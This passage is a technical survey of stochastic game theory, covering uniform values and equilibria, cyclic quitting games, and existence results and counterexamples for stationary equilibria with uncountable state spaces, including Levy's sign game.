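Mertens and Neyman announced in *Stochastic games have a value* (1982) that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a uniform value. Elon Kohlberg had proved this in 1974 for absorbing games, which have only one state that play can leave.

Their proof relies on a theorem that Truman Bewley and Kohlberg published in 1976. As β approaches 1, the normalised discounted value of each state converges, and near the limit it is a power series in some fractional power of 1 − β. The value of the game of waiting and acting, for example, was 1/(1 + √(1 − β)), which expands in powers of √(1 − β). Values of this form change slowly enough with β for player 1 to keep adjusting the discount factor without losing much value.

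Mertens and Neyman's policy does this. At each stage, player 1 chooses a fictitious discount factor and plays the stationary policy that would be optimal under that factor. Roughly, player 1 becomes more patient if the last payoff was higher than the value of the state reached and less patient if it was lower, but never less patient than at the start. In the Big Match, a run of Lefts makes player 1 less patient and therefore more likely to stop, much as in Blackwell and Ferguson's policy.

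The proof has two parts. First, the value of the current state never falls on average, apart from a small error, because player 1 always plays optimally for some discount factor close to 1. Second, the average payoff is not much lower than the average of these values. The running total of payoffs minus values determines the fictitious discount factor, and player 1 resets the total whenever it would fall below its starting level. Renault shows that the expected number of stages at that lowest level has a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the game, so the resets have a negligible effect on the average.

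### Uniform equilibria

In games that are not zero-sum, the counterpart of a uniform value is a uniform equilibrium payoff. A list of payoffs, one per player, is a uniform equilibrium payoff if for every ε > 0 some policy profile is an ε-equilibrium in every sufficiently long game and gives payoffs within ε of the list. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has one.

This guarantees less than Fink's theorem, because the policies may depend on the history and the equilibrium is only approximate. Solan and Vieille (2025) explain in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* that much of this literature also relies on threats to hold a deviator to the lowest payoff that the others can impose. The profile therefore need not be subgame perfect.

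A simpler way to try to obtain these equilibria would be to take stationary equilibria of the discounted game and let β approach 1. Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, prove that the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs converges, but the set of all equilibrium payoffs may not. In one of their examples, the latter set contains extra points only when some whole-number power of β equals 1/2, so it keeps changing as β approaches 1.

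But even convergent discounted payoffs may not be uniform equilibrium payoffs. Renault and Ziliotto cite an example by Sorin from 1984 in which the two sets have nothing in common. A variant of the Big Match shows how this can happen:

| | Player 2 picks Left | Player 2 picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1, 0 forever | 0, 2 forever |
| Player 1 continues | 0, 1, and play goes on | 1, 0, and play goes on |

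Player 1's payoffs are the same as before. For every positive β, the only stationary equilibrium has player 2 choose each action with probability 1/2 and player 1 stop with probability (1 − β)/(3 − β). The normalised payoffs are 1/2 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

In a long undiscounted game, player 1 can still guarantee almost 1/2 by keeping track of player 2's past choices. Player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by picking Left with probability 2/3 at every stage. A uniform equilibrium must therefore give the players at least 7/6 between them. They share only 1 per stage while player 1 continues, so player 1 must almost certainly stop eventually. The payoffs then lie on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the guarantees restrict them to the part from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). The discounted payoffs (1/2, 2/3) are not on that line, because discounted players lose a fixed share of the total while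 they wait for player 1 to stop.

### Three players who take turns

With three players, János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze found in 1997 that equilibrium play may have to be cyclic. In their example, each player either waits or quits at every stage. Payoffs are 0 until someone quits, and are then fixed forever:

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
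| Player 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players are arranged in a circle, with player 1 following player 3. A player who quits alone gets 1, and the next player round the circle gets 3. Each player would therefore like the player before them to quit.

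Suppose there were a stationary equilibrium in which the players quit with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃. By the table, a player who quits gets 1 minus the probability that the player before them quits.

If player 3 never quits, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and 0 by waiting, so player 1 quits for certain. Player 2 then gets 0 by quitting and at least 1 by waiting, so player 2 never quits. But then player 3 should quit for certain, which contradicts the assumption that player 3 never quits. By symmetry, all three players must quit with positive probability. None of them quits for certain, because the next player would then never quit.

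So every player is indifferent between quitting and waiting. If player 1 always waits, the expected payoff is x₃(3 − 2x₂)/(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃). Setting this equal to 1 − x₃ gives

x₂ = (2x₃ + x₃²)/(1 + x₃²),

which is greater than x₃. The same calculation for the other two players shows that x₃ is greater than x₁ and that x₁ is greater than x₂. These three inequalities can't all hold, so there is no stationary equilibrium. For small enough ε there is no stationary ε-equilibrium either.

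There is, however, an equilibrium in Markov policies. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at stages 1, 4, 7 and so on, player 2 at stages 2, 5, 8 and so on, and player 3 at stages 3, 6, 9 and so on. Let a be the expected payoff of the player whose turn it is, b that of the next player and c that of the third. Then

a = (1 + c)/2, b = (3 + a)/2 and c = b/2,

which gives a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1. The player whose turn it is gets 1 by quitting and 1 by waiting. The next player gets 2 by waiting and only 1/2 by quitting. The third player gets 1 either way. No single change is profitable. Longer deviations don't help either, because the other two players are certain to end the game eventually.

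The stage number doesn't affect payoffs, and each player takes it into account only because the others do. A stationary policy can't represent this convention.

With discounting, the game has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. In one such equilibrium at β = 0.99, each player quits with probability about 0.0096 at every stage. As in the Big Match, that probability goes to 0 as β approaches 1, and in the limit nobody quits and everyone gets 0. If undiscounted players all quit with probability 0.0096, each would get about 1.33 on average, but any one of them could get 1.50 by never quitting.

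### More than two players

Eilon Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. In 2002, Solan and Vieille proved existence for games with any number of players and states, but allowed a mediator to send the players private signals at every stage.

The way signals help is easier to see in quitting games, such as the cyclic example. Eilon and Omri Solan showed in 2020 that these games have approximate equilibria for any number of players if everyone sees a public random signal before each stage. The past signals determine which player may quit next and with what small probability.

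Nobody knows whether every finite game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff without signals. Neyman's July 2026 paper, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, describes this as open. Solan and Vieille call a closely related question, about payoffs in the infinite game itself, one of the main open problems in game theory.

Their own paper of December 2025 settles the question for a class of absorbing games in which all payoffs are 0 until play ends and every final payoff is positive. Two joint actions that keep play going are linked if a change by one player leads from one to the other. The main condition is that no linked group consists of all combinations of some set of actions for each player. For example, suppose that two players each choose A or B, and play ends only if both choose B. The other three joint actions form one linked group, but they are not all the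 combinations of A and B, so the condition holds. Both players have to change at once to end the game from (A, A).

The proof builds long-run play from approximate equilibria of games that end after a fixed number of stages. Each game's final payoffs are the payoffs from the next game's approximate equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover quitting games, where play continues only if everybody waits, because everybody waiting is a single joint action that forms a linked group by itself and trivially contains all combinations of its own actions.

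Stopping games generalize quitting games by letting the payoffs from stopping change over time and depend on random events. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) prove that every three-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0 if the payoffs satisfy a mild bound. Part of the proof uses cyclic policies like those of Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze. For more than three players, they also assume that the random events the players will observe are always rich enough to replace public signals. Simon and colleagues don't know whether the theorem holds without this assumption.

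### When stationary equilibria survive

The Big Match and the cyclic example both contain an action that nobody can undo. If play can always return, stationary policies often work even without discounting. Suppose that, after player 1 stops in the Big Match, each later stage has a 1% chance of returning play to the live state once its payoff is made. Player 1 can then stop with probability 1/102 whenever the state is live, so a cycle averages 102 live stages and 100 frozen ones. Player 1 earns an average of 101 points per cycle whether player 2 always picks Left or always picks Right, although with Right all the points come before stopping. The average per stage is therefore 101/202 = 1/2, and this policy, together with a coin toss by player 2, is a stationary equilibrium.

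The best-known condition of this kind is irreducibility. A finite game is irreducible if, whatever pure stationary policies the players use, play eventually enters the same set of states and keeps revisiting every state in it. Long-run average payoffs then vary continuously with stationary policies and don't depend on the starting state. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp proved in 1966 that irreducible zero-sum games have optimal stationary policies, and Matthew Sobel proved in 1971 that irreducible games with general payoffs have stationary equilibria.

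Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman showed in 1969 that zero-sum games also have optimal stationary policies if only one player has a choice in each state, even when some actions are irreversible. This result doesn't extend to general payoffs. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (Hansen and Raskin, 2019) gives a counterexample in which two players alternately choose whether to try to quit. If player 1 succeeds, both win with probability 2/3. If player 2 succeeds, both win with probability 1/3. Player 1 also wins if nobody ever quits, but player 2 risks losing individually each time player 2 chooses not to quit.

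If player 2 never tries to quit, neither does player 1. Player 2 is then certain to lose and would rather quit. If player 2 tries to quit with any positive probability, someone will eventually succeed, so player 1 tries at every turn to get the better odds. But then player 2 would rather leave the quitting to player 1. So no pair of stationary policies is an equilibrium, though stationary ε-equilibria exist for every ε > 0.

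This failure depends partly on how the game defines its states. Play can continue after player 2 has lost, but the state doesn't record that loss. Hansen and Raskin describe an equilibrium in which player 2 leaves quitting to player 1 until player 2 has lost, then tries to quit at every turn. If the state included whether player 2 had lost, these policies would be stationary.

Even where stationary equilibria exist, finding one with acceptable payoffs can be hard. In *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025) consider games where one player moves at a time and payoffs come only at the end. Deciding whether such a game has a stationary equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. They also construct a five-player game in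 which any such equilibrium needs probabilities so small that writing them as ordinary decimals would take exponentially many digits.

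## Uncountably many states: results short of a stationary equilibrium

With discounting, a stationary equilibrium exists in every game with bounded payoffs, finitely many actions and a finite or countable set of states. Many models have uncountably many states because the state is a continuous quantity, such as the weight of a fish stock, a price or a ship's position on a map.

In David Levhari and Leonard Mirman's 1980 fishing model, the state is a stock x between 0 and 1. Two countries catch amounts a₁ and a₂, and each country's payoff is the logarithm of its catch. Next season's stock is (x − a₁ − a₂)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Calculus gives a stationary equilibrium in which each country catches the share (1 − αβ)/(2 − αβ) of the current stock. With α = 1/2 and β = 0.8, each catches 37.5% of the stock, so together they catch 75%. They would maximise their joint payoff by catching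 only 60% in total.

Rounding stocks to a grid would make the model finite, but the growth formula and the calculus would no longer fit, and the equilibria might depend on the grid. A general existence theorem for uncountable state spaces would be better, but counterexamples from 2013 to 2015 rule one out. Researchers have proved weaker general results, each of which gives up some part of the definition of a stationary equilibrium.

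### Measurable policies

As with a single decision-maker, expected payoffs over a continuum of states are defined only for measurable functions, so a policy must be a measurable function of the state.

Requiring measurable policies can decide whether an equilibrium exists. Suppose a game has finitely many actions, each joint action leads to one definite next state, and each state has only countably many possible predecessors. The states can then be grouped into families, with two states in the same family if some chain of moves, forwards or backwards, connects them. Each family is countable, so it has a stationary equilibrium by the existence theorem for countably many states. Picking one equilibrium for every family gives a stationary profile in which no player gains by deviating in any state. But this takes uncountably many arbitrary picks, and the combined policies need not be measurable.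 If the starting state is random, the players may then have no well-defined expected payoff. Levy notes that one can drop measurability in some games of this kind, but only by accepting policies that nobody can construct.

Auxiliary games raise a similar problem, since the game in each state may have several equilibria and a policy must specify one. Kazimierz Kuratowski and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved in 1965 that a measurable choice exists if the sets to choose from are nonempty and compact and vary measurably with the state. Nowak's *N–Person Stochastic Games* verifies these conditions for the equilibria of the auxiliary games.

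That is enough to solve games with a fixed number of stages. The players choose an equilibrium of the last stage's game in every state, use the resulting values to build the auxiliary games one stage earlier, and work backwards to obtain an equilibrium in Markov policies. In a discounted game with finitely many actions, players can follow the equilibrium policies of the n-stage game for the first n stages and do anything afterwards. If no stage payoff exceeds M in absolute value, no player can gain more than 2βⁿM/(1 − β) by deviating. With M = 1 and β = 0.8, this bound is below 0.01 when n = 31.

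These policies depend on the stage number and don't specify actions after stage n. One might try to get an exact stationary equilibrium by letting n grow and taking a limit, as one can with finitely many states.

### Where the 1964 proof breaks

Fan and Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem covers infinite-dimensional sets, but it requires a compact domain and a closed graph. Both properties depend on how we define convergence for sequences of policies or values. Convergence in every state gives both when there are countably many states, but it doesn't give compactness when there are uncountably many.

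To see this, let the states be the numbers from 0 to 1. Let f₁ be 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half. Let f₂ alternate between 0 and 1 on successive quarters, f₃ on successive eighths, and so on. Any two of these functions differ on exactly half of the states, so no subsequence converges at every state.

Their averages over any interval of states do approach 1/2. Over the states from 0 to 0.3, for example, the first five functions average 0, 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.48. In this weaker sense, called weak convergence, the functions converge to the constant 1/2. Under weak convergence the domain is compact, but the graph is no longer closed.

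Suppose that two players meet in a new state at every stage, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever they do, and that the payoffs in every state are

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If either player picks A with positive probability, the other strictly prefers A. The table's only equilibria are therefore both players picking A, with payoff 1, and both picking B, with payoff 0. Actions don't affect later states, so for every k there is a stationary equilibrium in which both players pick A in states where fₖ is 1 and B in states where fₖ is 0.

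As k grows, the stage payoffs converge weakly to 1/2, which is not an equilibrium payoff in any state. The policies converge weakly to picking A with probability 1/2. If both players do that independently, each gets 1/4 rather than the limiting payoff of 1/2, and either could get 1/2 by picking A for certain. So the limit of these equilibria is not an equilibrium.

The difficulty is that the set of equilibrium payoffs, here {0, 1}, is not convex. Rapid oscillation between its points produces limits anywhere in its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. He and Sun describe the failure using a map that takes a guess v about continuation values and returns every measurable function that picks an equilibrium payoff of the auxiliary game in each state. In general, the map's images are neither convex nor closed, and its graph is not closed.

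Takahashi's map avoided the nonconvexity by having each player reply to the others' old policies. This still avoids it here, but the closed-graph property fails because expected payoffs contain products of different players' probabilities, and the weak limit of a product need not be the product of the weak limits. In the example, fₖ × fₖ equals fₖ and converges weakly to 1/2, while the product of the limits is 1/4.

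Several authors have made errors because of this gap. In 1973, Matthew Sobel published an argument that stationary equilibria exist with general state spaces, but Federgruen later pointed out a flaw in it. Levy also lists incorrect proofs by Rabah Amir in 1991 and Subir Chakrabarti in 1999 of a weaker claim about subgame-perfect equilibria in Markov policies.

### Absolutely continuous transitions

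Most of the positive results assume absolutely continuous transitions. There must be one probability measure μ on the states such that, for every state s and joint action a, the next state has a density z(s′ | s, a) with respect to μ. The expected continuation value is then

∫ v(s′) z(s′ | s, a) μ(ds′).

The fishing model violates this condition. Each catch determines the next stock exactly, so μ would have to give positive probability to every possible stock, and a probability measure can do that for at most countably many. If random weather multiplies the remaining stock by a factor spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, the next stock has a density as long as some fish remain. Economists often justify the condition by citing such noise.

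Under this condition, if guesses vₖ converge weakly to v, the integral above converges for every state and joint action, so every entry of every auxiliary game does too. The condition also implies that a set of states with probability zero under μ has probability zero at every later stage, so behaviour there cannot affect expected future payoffs.

When there are infinitely many actions, existence theorems also require the densities to vary continuously with the joint action. Nowak requires the average gap between the densities at aₖ and a, ∫ |z(s′ | s, aₖ) − z(s′ | s, a)| μ(ds′), to tend to zero whenever aₖ tends to a. Payoffs must also be continuous in the actions, but neither payoffs nor densities need to be continuous in the state.

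### Equilibrium from almost every starting state

In 1976, C. J. Himmelberg, T. Parthasarathy, T. E. S. Raghavan and F. S. Van Vleck proved that stationary policies exist from which no player gains by deviating, except perhaps when play starts in a set of states with probability zero. Their theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions, under what He and Sun call strong separability conditions. Each payoff must be the sum of one term that depends only on the state and player 1's action and another that depends only on the state and player 2's action, and the transition probabilities must split in the same way.

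Separability helps because it removes the products that caused trouble in the example. Player i's expected payoff in state s becomes

Σ π₁(a₁ | s) g₁(s, a₁) + Σ π₂(a₂ | s) g₂(s, a₂),

where each g combines a payoff term with a discounted continuation value. With absolutely continuous transitions, g₁ and g₂ converge in every state when the guesses converge weakly. Multiplying a weakly convergent policy by a function that converges in every state causes no difficulty, so limits preserve both the values and the optimality of the policies. The graph is closed, and the fixed-point theorem applies.

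Changes on a set of probability zero don't affect weak convergence, so the fixed point satisfies the equilibrium conditions only in almost every state. When transitions are absolutely continuous, the exceptions are easily repaired by having the players in each exceptional state use an equilibrium of the auxiliary game built from the existing continuation values. Play returns to the exceptional states with probability zero, so those continuation values stay correct. Levy credits this observation to a 1982 paper by Parthasarathy. The restriction to almost every starting state is therefore minor under absolute continuity. The separability conditions are much more restrictive, since they exclude even the table with actions A and B, where a player's gain from A depends on what the other player does.

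### Approximate equilibria and finite models

Separability isn't needed for a stationary ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. In 1980, Ward Whitt proved that such equilibria exist if payoffs and transitions are uniformly continuous. He approximated the game with games that have countably many states. In 1985, Nowak used a different approximation to prove existence for absolutely continuous transitions, without assuming any continuity in the state.

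With finitely many actions, a short argument gives Nowak's conclusion. One can group the states into cells, each with a chosen representative state. For each joint action, the payoffs at any state in the cell differ from those at the representative by at most δ, and the average gap between the two states' densities is at most η. States in one cell need not be near each other. Countably many cells are enough, because some countable list of densities approximates every density as closely as one likes.

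We now replace every state's payoffs and transitions with those of its cell's representative. Only the cell matters in the new game, so we can treat it as a game with countably many states, which has an exact stationary equilibrium. The players then use that equilibrium in the original game, behaving the same way throughout each cell.

Let D be the largest difference that the replacement can make to the value of a given policy profile. Today's payoff changes by at most δ. Tomorrow's expected value changes by at most D plus ηM/(1 − β), because no continuation value exceeds M/(1 − β) in size. Hence D ≤ δ + β(D + ηM/(1 − β)), or

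D ≤ [δ + βηM/(1 − β)]/(1 − β).

A deviation gains nothing in the new game, so it gains at most 2D in the original one. With M = 1, β = 0.8 and δ = η = 0.001, 2D is 0.05.

If the set of states is compact and the payoffs and densities vary continuously with the state, finitely many cells are enough. For example, suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and moving the state by some distance changes the payoffs and densities by at most that distance. Then 500 equal intervals guarantee ε = 0.05 at β = 0.8, but the same guarantee requires 200,000 at β = 0.99. In 2024, control theorists gave explicit finite models of this kind under mild continuity conditions. They handled state spaces that are not compact by first cutting them down to compact ones.

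This may be enough for applied work, since numerical methods produce approximate equilibria anyway. But making ε smaller doesn't necessarily lead to an exact equilibrium, because as the cells shrink, the policies may oscillate faster and faster, like the functions fₖ, and their limit may fail to be an equilibrium. The approximation also relies on transitions having densities. With deterministic transitions, even stationary ε-equilibria can fail to exist.

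### A public random signal

Limits of equilibrium payoffs lie in the convex hull, so one solution is to let the players achieve every payoff in it. Nowak and Raghavan did this in 1992 by adding a public signal. At each stage, all players see a new random number ξ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else in the game. A stationary policy may now depend on the current state and the current signal. They proved that an equilibrium in such policies exists if the transitions are absolutely continuous and satisfy Nowak's continuity condition.

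Nowak gives the proof in full. For a guess v, let P_v(s) be the set of equilibrium payoff vectors of the auxiliary game at s. A map sends v to the set of measurable functions w with w(s) in the convex hull of P_v(s) for almost every s. Each image is nonempty by measurable selection and convex by construction.

To show that the graph is closed, suppose that vₖ converges weakly to v, wₖ belongs to the image of vₖ, and wₖ converges weakly to w. The auxiliary games converge in every state, so limits of their equilibrium payoffs are equilibrium payoffs of the limiting games. By a theorem of Stanisław Mazur, suitable averages of the functions wₖ converge to w in almost every state. Averages of points close to a convex set are also close to it, which need not be true of a nonconvex set, so w(s) lies in the convex hull of P_v(s) for almost every s.

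The fixed-point theorem now gives a v such that v(s) itself lies in the convex hull of P_v(s), for almost every s. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 points of the set. With n players,

v(s) = λ₁(s)u₁(s) + … + λₙ₊₁(s)uₙ₊₁(s),

where each uⱼ(s) is the payoff vector of some equilibrium of the auxiliary game, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. One can choose the weights and equilibria measurably, and repair the exceptional states as before.

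The players use the signal to decide which equilibrium to play, choosing the first if ξ is at most λ₁(s), the second if ξ lies between λ₁(s) and λ₁(s) + λ₂(s), and so on. Whatever the signal, they play an equilibrium of the auxiliary game, and tomorrow's signal makes that game's continuation values correct on average. The profile therefore passes the one-step deviation test. In the game with actions A and B, both players could pick A when ξ is at most 1/2 and B otherwise, which yields the payoff of 1/2 that independent choices could not support.

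Darrell Duffie, John Geanakoplos, Andreu Mas-Colell and Andrew McLennan published a related theorem in 1994. They made stronger assumptions about the transitions but also found an equilibrium under which the sequence of states is ergodic, meaning that the frequency of each set of states converges to a fixed number over time. Ergodicity matters to economists who compare models with long series of data.

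Nowak extended the 1992 theorem to long-run average payoffs by letting β approach 1. The extension requires that, under every stationary profile, the distribution of the state after n stages converges geometrically, at a rate common to all profiles, to a limit that doesn't depend on the starting state. The Big Match violates this condition because stopping has permanent effects.

Whether adding a public signal is harmless depends on the application. Traders can all watch the same irrelevant number on a screen, but in equilibrium they must also agree on what it means in every state. Mertens and Parthasarathy, in *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games*, wanted players to act only on past physical observations, not on "some mythical common expectation for the future" that suddenly becomes public.

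### Equilibria that depend on the past

Jean-François Mertens and T. E. S. Parthasarathy proved in 1987 that discounted games with general state spaces have subgame-perfect equilibria without any signals, though the policies may depend on the history. Their theorem does not require the transitions to be absolutely continuous. If each player has finitely many actions, the transitions only need to be measurable, so they can be deterministic.

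The proof narrows down the possible equilibrium payoffs. Let N₀(s) be the set of payoff vectors whose entries are at most M/(1 − β) in absolute value. Let N₁(s) be the set of equilibrium payoffs of all auxiliary games at s whose continuation values come from N₀, define N₂(s) in the same way using continuation values from N₁, and so on. These sets are nested and, with suitable limits added, compact, so their intersection N(s) is nonempty.

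Taking limits reintroduces the convex hull, because continuation values chosen from Nₖ may oscillate. Aleksei Lyapunov's theorem on measures without atoms, which give no single state positive probability, removes it again. Suppose that tomorrow's value can be 0 or 1 in every state between 0 and 1, and that today's equilibrium relies on an expected value of 1/2. If tomorrow's state is uniformly distributed, the players can promise each other 1 in the states below 1/2 and 0 in the rest. They can keep these promises in every state, and the expected value is 1/2.

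The right promise may depend on what the players do today. Suppose a different joint action gives tomorrow's state the density 2s′, which favours high states. The same promise is then worth only 1/4, and the players must promise 1 in all states below about 0.707 to bring the value back to 1/2. They therefore have to remember today's actions tomorrow, even if those actions no longer affect anyone's payoffs. Mertens and Parthasarathy give this as the basic reason their equilibria are not stationary.

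Once the players can convert promises in this way, every payoff in N(s) is an equilibrium payoff of an auxiliary game at s whose continuation values also belong to N. The players start with one such payoff vector as a promise, play the equilibrium that delivers it, and carry the new promise into the next state. Because of discounting, any discrepancy after n stages counts for at most a constant multiple of βⁿ, so they receive what they were promised. No player gains from a one-step deviation after any history, so the profile is subgame perfect. The resulting policy is a fixed function of the current state and promise.

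The remaining difficulty is to make all these choices jointly measurable in the state, the promise and the actions. Mertens proved a special selection theorem for this purpose, and *Existence of SPE in Discounted Stochastic Games; Revisited and Simplified* (Levy, 2015) explains it in a shorter version of the proof. *Discounted Stochastic Games* (Solan, 1998) gives an alternative proof that finds the candidate payoffs as limits of approximate equilibria. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria for Stochastic Games* (Maitra and Sudderth, 2007) allows payoffs that are not discounted sums, provided the first several states determine them almost completely.

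With infinitely many actions, the theorem needs a strong condition called norm continuity: a small change in the actions must change the probabilities of all sets of next states by a uniformly small amount. A deterministic fishing model violates this condition. Catches of 10 and 10.001 tonnes leave different stocks for certain, so switching from one catch to the other drops the probability of the first stock from 1 to 0. Adding random weather to the model usually restores norm continuity.

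Mertens and Parthasarathy use a one-player example to show why a weaker kind of continuity would not support their proof. In game m, the player names a whole number i. Naming 0 pays 1/2, naming a number above m pays m/i, and naming anything else pays 0. The best choice is m + 1, which pays m/(m + 1), so the best payoff approaches 1 as m grows. But the payoff from naming any particular positive number falls to 0, so the best choice in the limiting game is 0, which pays only 1/2. In 1995, Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson gave a two-stage game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Levy notes that writing it as a stochastic game requires transitions that violate norm continuity.

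### Remembering only the previous state

Players often need much less memory than the 1987 theorem allows. Lyapunov's theorem can match expectations under finitely many distributions at once. In the example with two joint actions, the players can promise 1 in the states between 1/4 and 3/4. This interval has probability 1/2 under both the uniform distribution and the density 2s′ (since 9/16 − 1/16 = 1/2), so the same promise works after either joint action. Levy points out that players with finitely many actions therefore don't need to remember past actions.

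Players may still need to remember the previous state, because the distribution of the next state can vary with it in infinitely many ways. Suppose tomorrow's state is uniformly distributed over an interval that depends on today's state, and any interval is possible. Suppose also that the promise is either 0 or 1 in each of tomorrow's states. A single promise with an expected value of 1/2 in every case would have to equal 1 on exactly half of every interval. No measurable set fills exactly half of every interval, so the promise must vary with today's state.

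Paulo Barelli and John Duggan proved in 2014 that equilibria exist in policies that use the current state, the previous state and the previous actions. Jaskiewicz and Nowak (2016), in *Stationary Almost Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, removed the dependence on previous actions under the stronger assumption that the next-state distribution is a mixture of finitely many distributions, all with densities with respect to one measure. The component distributions may depend on the current state, but actions affect only the weights. Any game with finitely many actions and absolutely continuous transitions satisfies this assumption, because each joint action can have its own component.

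Their proof starts from the same kind of fixed point as the public-signal theorem, a function v with v(s) in the convex hull of P_v(s). When μ has no atoms, they can replace v, for each current state s, with a promise that assigns an actual equilibrium payoff from P_v(s′) to every next state s′ and has the same expected value as v under every component distribution. The auxiliary games therefore stay the same. When the players reach s′, the previous state s, instead of a random signal, determines which equilibrium they play.

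These equilibria are subgame perfect and use one fixed rule at every stage, but they are not Markov perfect in Maskin and Tirole's sense. The previous state no longer affects anyone's payoffs, and players respond to it only because the others do. The Markov restriction was meant to exclude this kind of dependence. Levy and McLennan's counterexample shows that some games have no stationary equilibrium in which players respond only to the current state, even with finitely many actions and absolutely continuous transitions.

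## 2013 to 2015: discounted games with no stationary equilibrium

In 2013, Yehuda Levy showed that discounted games with uncountable state spaces can lack a stationary equilibrium even when they have finitely many players and actions. Levy gave two examples. One has deterministic transitions, as in the fishing model. *A Discounted Stochastic Game with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy 2012) had already presented this example, and it still stands. The other was supposed to have absolutely continuous transitions, but Andrew McLennan found an error in it. Levy then devised a replacement, which the two published in 2015.

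### The sign game

A state of the deterministic game consists of an infinite string of plus and minus signs and the player whose turn it is, called the mover. The players take turns in a fixed order. The mover plays L or R, and nobody else's action has any effect. Play then either ends, with payoffs of 0 forever, or continues with the next player and the same string without its first sign. There is a continuum of states because each string can stand for the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1.

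At each stage, only the mover and the previous mover receive payoffs:

| Leading sign | Action | Mover gets | Previous mover gets | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | L | 0 | 1/β | Play continues |
| + | R | 0.3 | 0 | Play ends |
| − | L | 0.7 | 1/β | Play ends |
| − | R | 0 | 0 | Play continues |

The payoff of 1/β arrives one stage after the previous mover's own turn, so it was worth exactly 1 at that turn. Let ℓ be the probability that the next mover will play L if play continues. The mover's two actions are then worth

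| Leading sign | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| + | ℓ | 0.3 |
| − | 0.7 | ℓ |

The mover wants to play the next mover's likely action if the sign is plus, and the opposite action if it is minus.

These figures leave out what the mover will earn when they move again. Levy uses enough players to make those later payoffs worth less than δ, where δ < 1/40. With β = 0.8, 25 players are enough.

### Best replies

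A mover facing a plus sign is indifferent when ℓ is about 0.3, and a mover facing a minus sign when ℓ is about 0.7. Levy proves a lemma that leaves some room around these values. In any stationary ε-equilibrium with ε below δ/20, the following holds:

| Leading sign | If the next mover plays L with probability | then the mover plays L with probability |
|---|---|---|
| + | below 1/5 | below δ |
| + | above 2/5 | above 1 − δ |
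| − | below 3/5 | above 1 − δ |
| − | above 4/5 | below δ |

In the second row, L is worth more than 2/5 and R is worth 3/10, so even after allowing for errors of size δ, L is better by at least 1/20. Playing R with probability r therefore loses at least r/20. In an ε-equilibrium this loss is at most ε, so r is at most 20ε, which is less than δ.

Call a state nearly pure if the mover there plays one action with probability above 1 − δ. The lemma has two consequences:

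- If the next state in the string's sequence is nearly pure, the current state is too. The two movers play the same action if the current leading sign is plus, and opposite actions if it is minus.
- Every state has two possible predecessors, one with an extra plus sign in front and one with an extra minus sign. At least one of them is nearly pure.

The second consequence holds because the probability of L in any state is above 2/5 or below 3/5. If it is above 2/5, the predecessor with the plus sign plays a nearly pure strategy. If it is below 3/5, the predecessor with the minus sign does. No mixture between L and R can leave both predecessors indifferent, because the first is indifferent when the probability of L is near 0.3 and the second when it is near 0.7.

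### Why almost every state is nearly pure

Suppose we pick a state at random, choosing the mover with equal probabilities and tossing a fair coin for each sign. Let x be the probability that this state is not nearly pure. Deleting the first sign gives a state with the same distribution, so the next state also has probability x of not being nearly pure.

The current state can fail to be nearly pure only if the next state also fails. Even then, at most one of the next state's two predecessors fails, and the coin toss for the leading sign makes the two equally likely. Therefore x ≤ x/2, so x = 0.

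So in almost every state, the policies select one action, except with probability at most δ. Moving along the string, the selected action changes at each minus sign and stays the same at each plus sign. If two strings differ in a single sign, they are identical beyond it, so the selected actions there are the same. Between there and the start, one string has exactly one more minus sign than the other. Flipping any one sign, however far along the string, therefore flips the selected action at the start.

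### Why no measurable policy can do this

The players would need to know whether the number of minus signs in the string is even or odd, but almost every string has infinitely many minus signs, so that number is neither.

To turn this into a proof, suppose that a measurable rule selects L or R for almost every string and that flipping any one sign flips the selection. Even if a measurable rule depends on infinitely many coin tosses, we can guess its selection from the first k of them, with as small a probability of error as we like if k is large enough. But flipping sign k + 1 reverses the selection and leaves the first k signs unchanged, so L and R are equally likely given the first k signs. The guess is therefore right only half the time, however large k is, which is a contradiction.

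Levy reaches the same conclusion with the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law. Under this law, an event that depends on a sequence of independent tosses of the same coin has probability 0 or 1 if exchanging the results of any two tosses never affects whether it happens. Exchanging two signs in a string changes both or neither, so it never affects the selected action. The set of strings where the players select L should therefore have probability 0 or 1. But flipping the first sign turns L into R, so the probability is 1/2.

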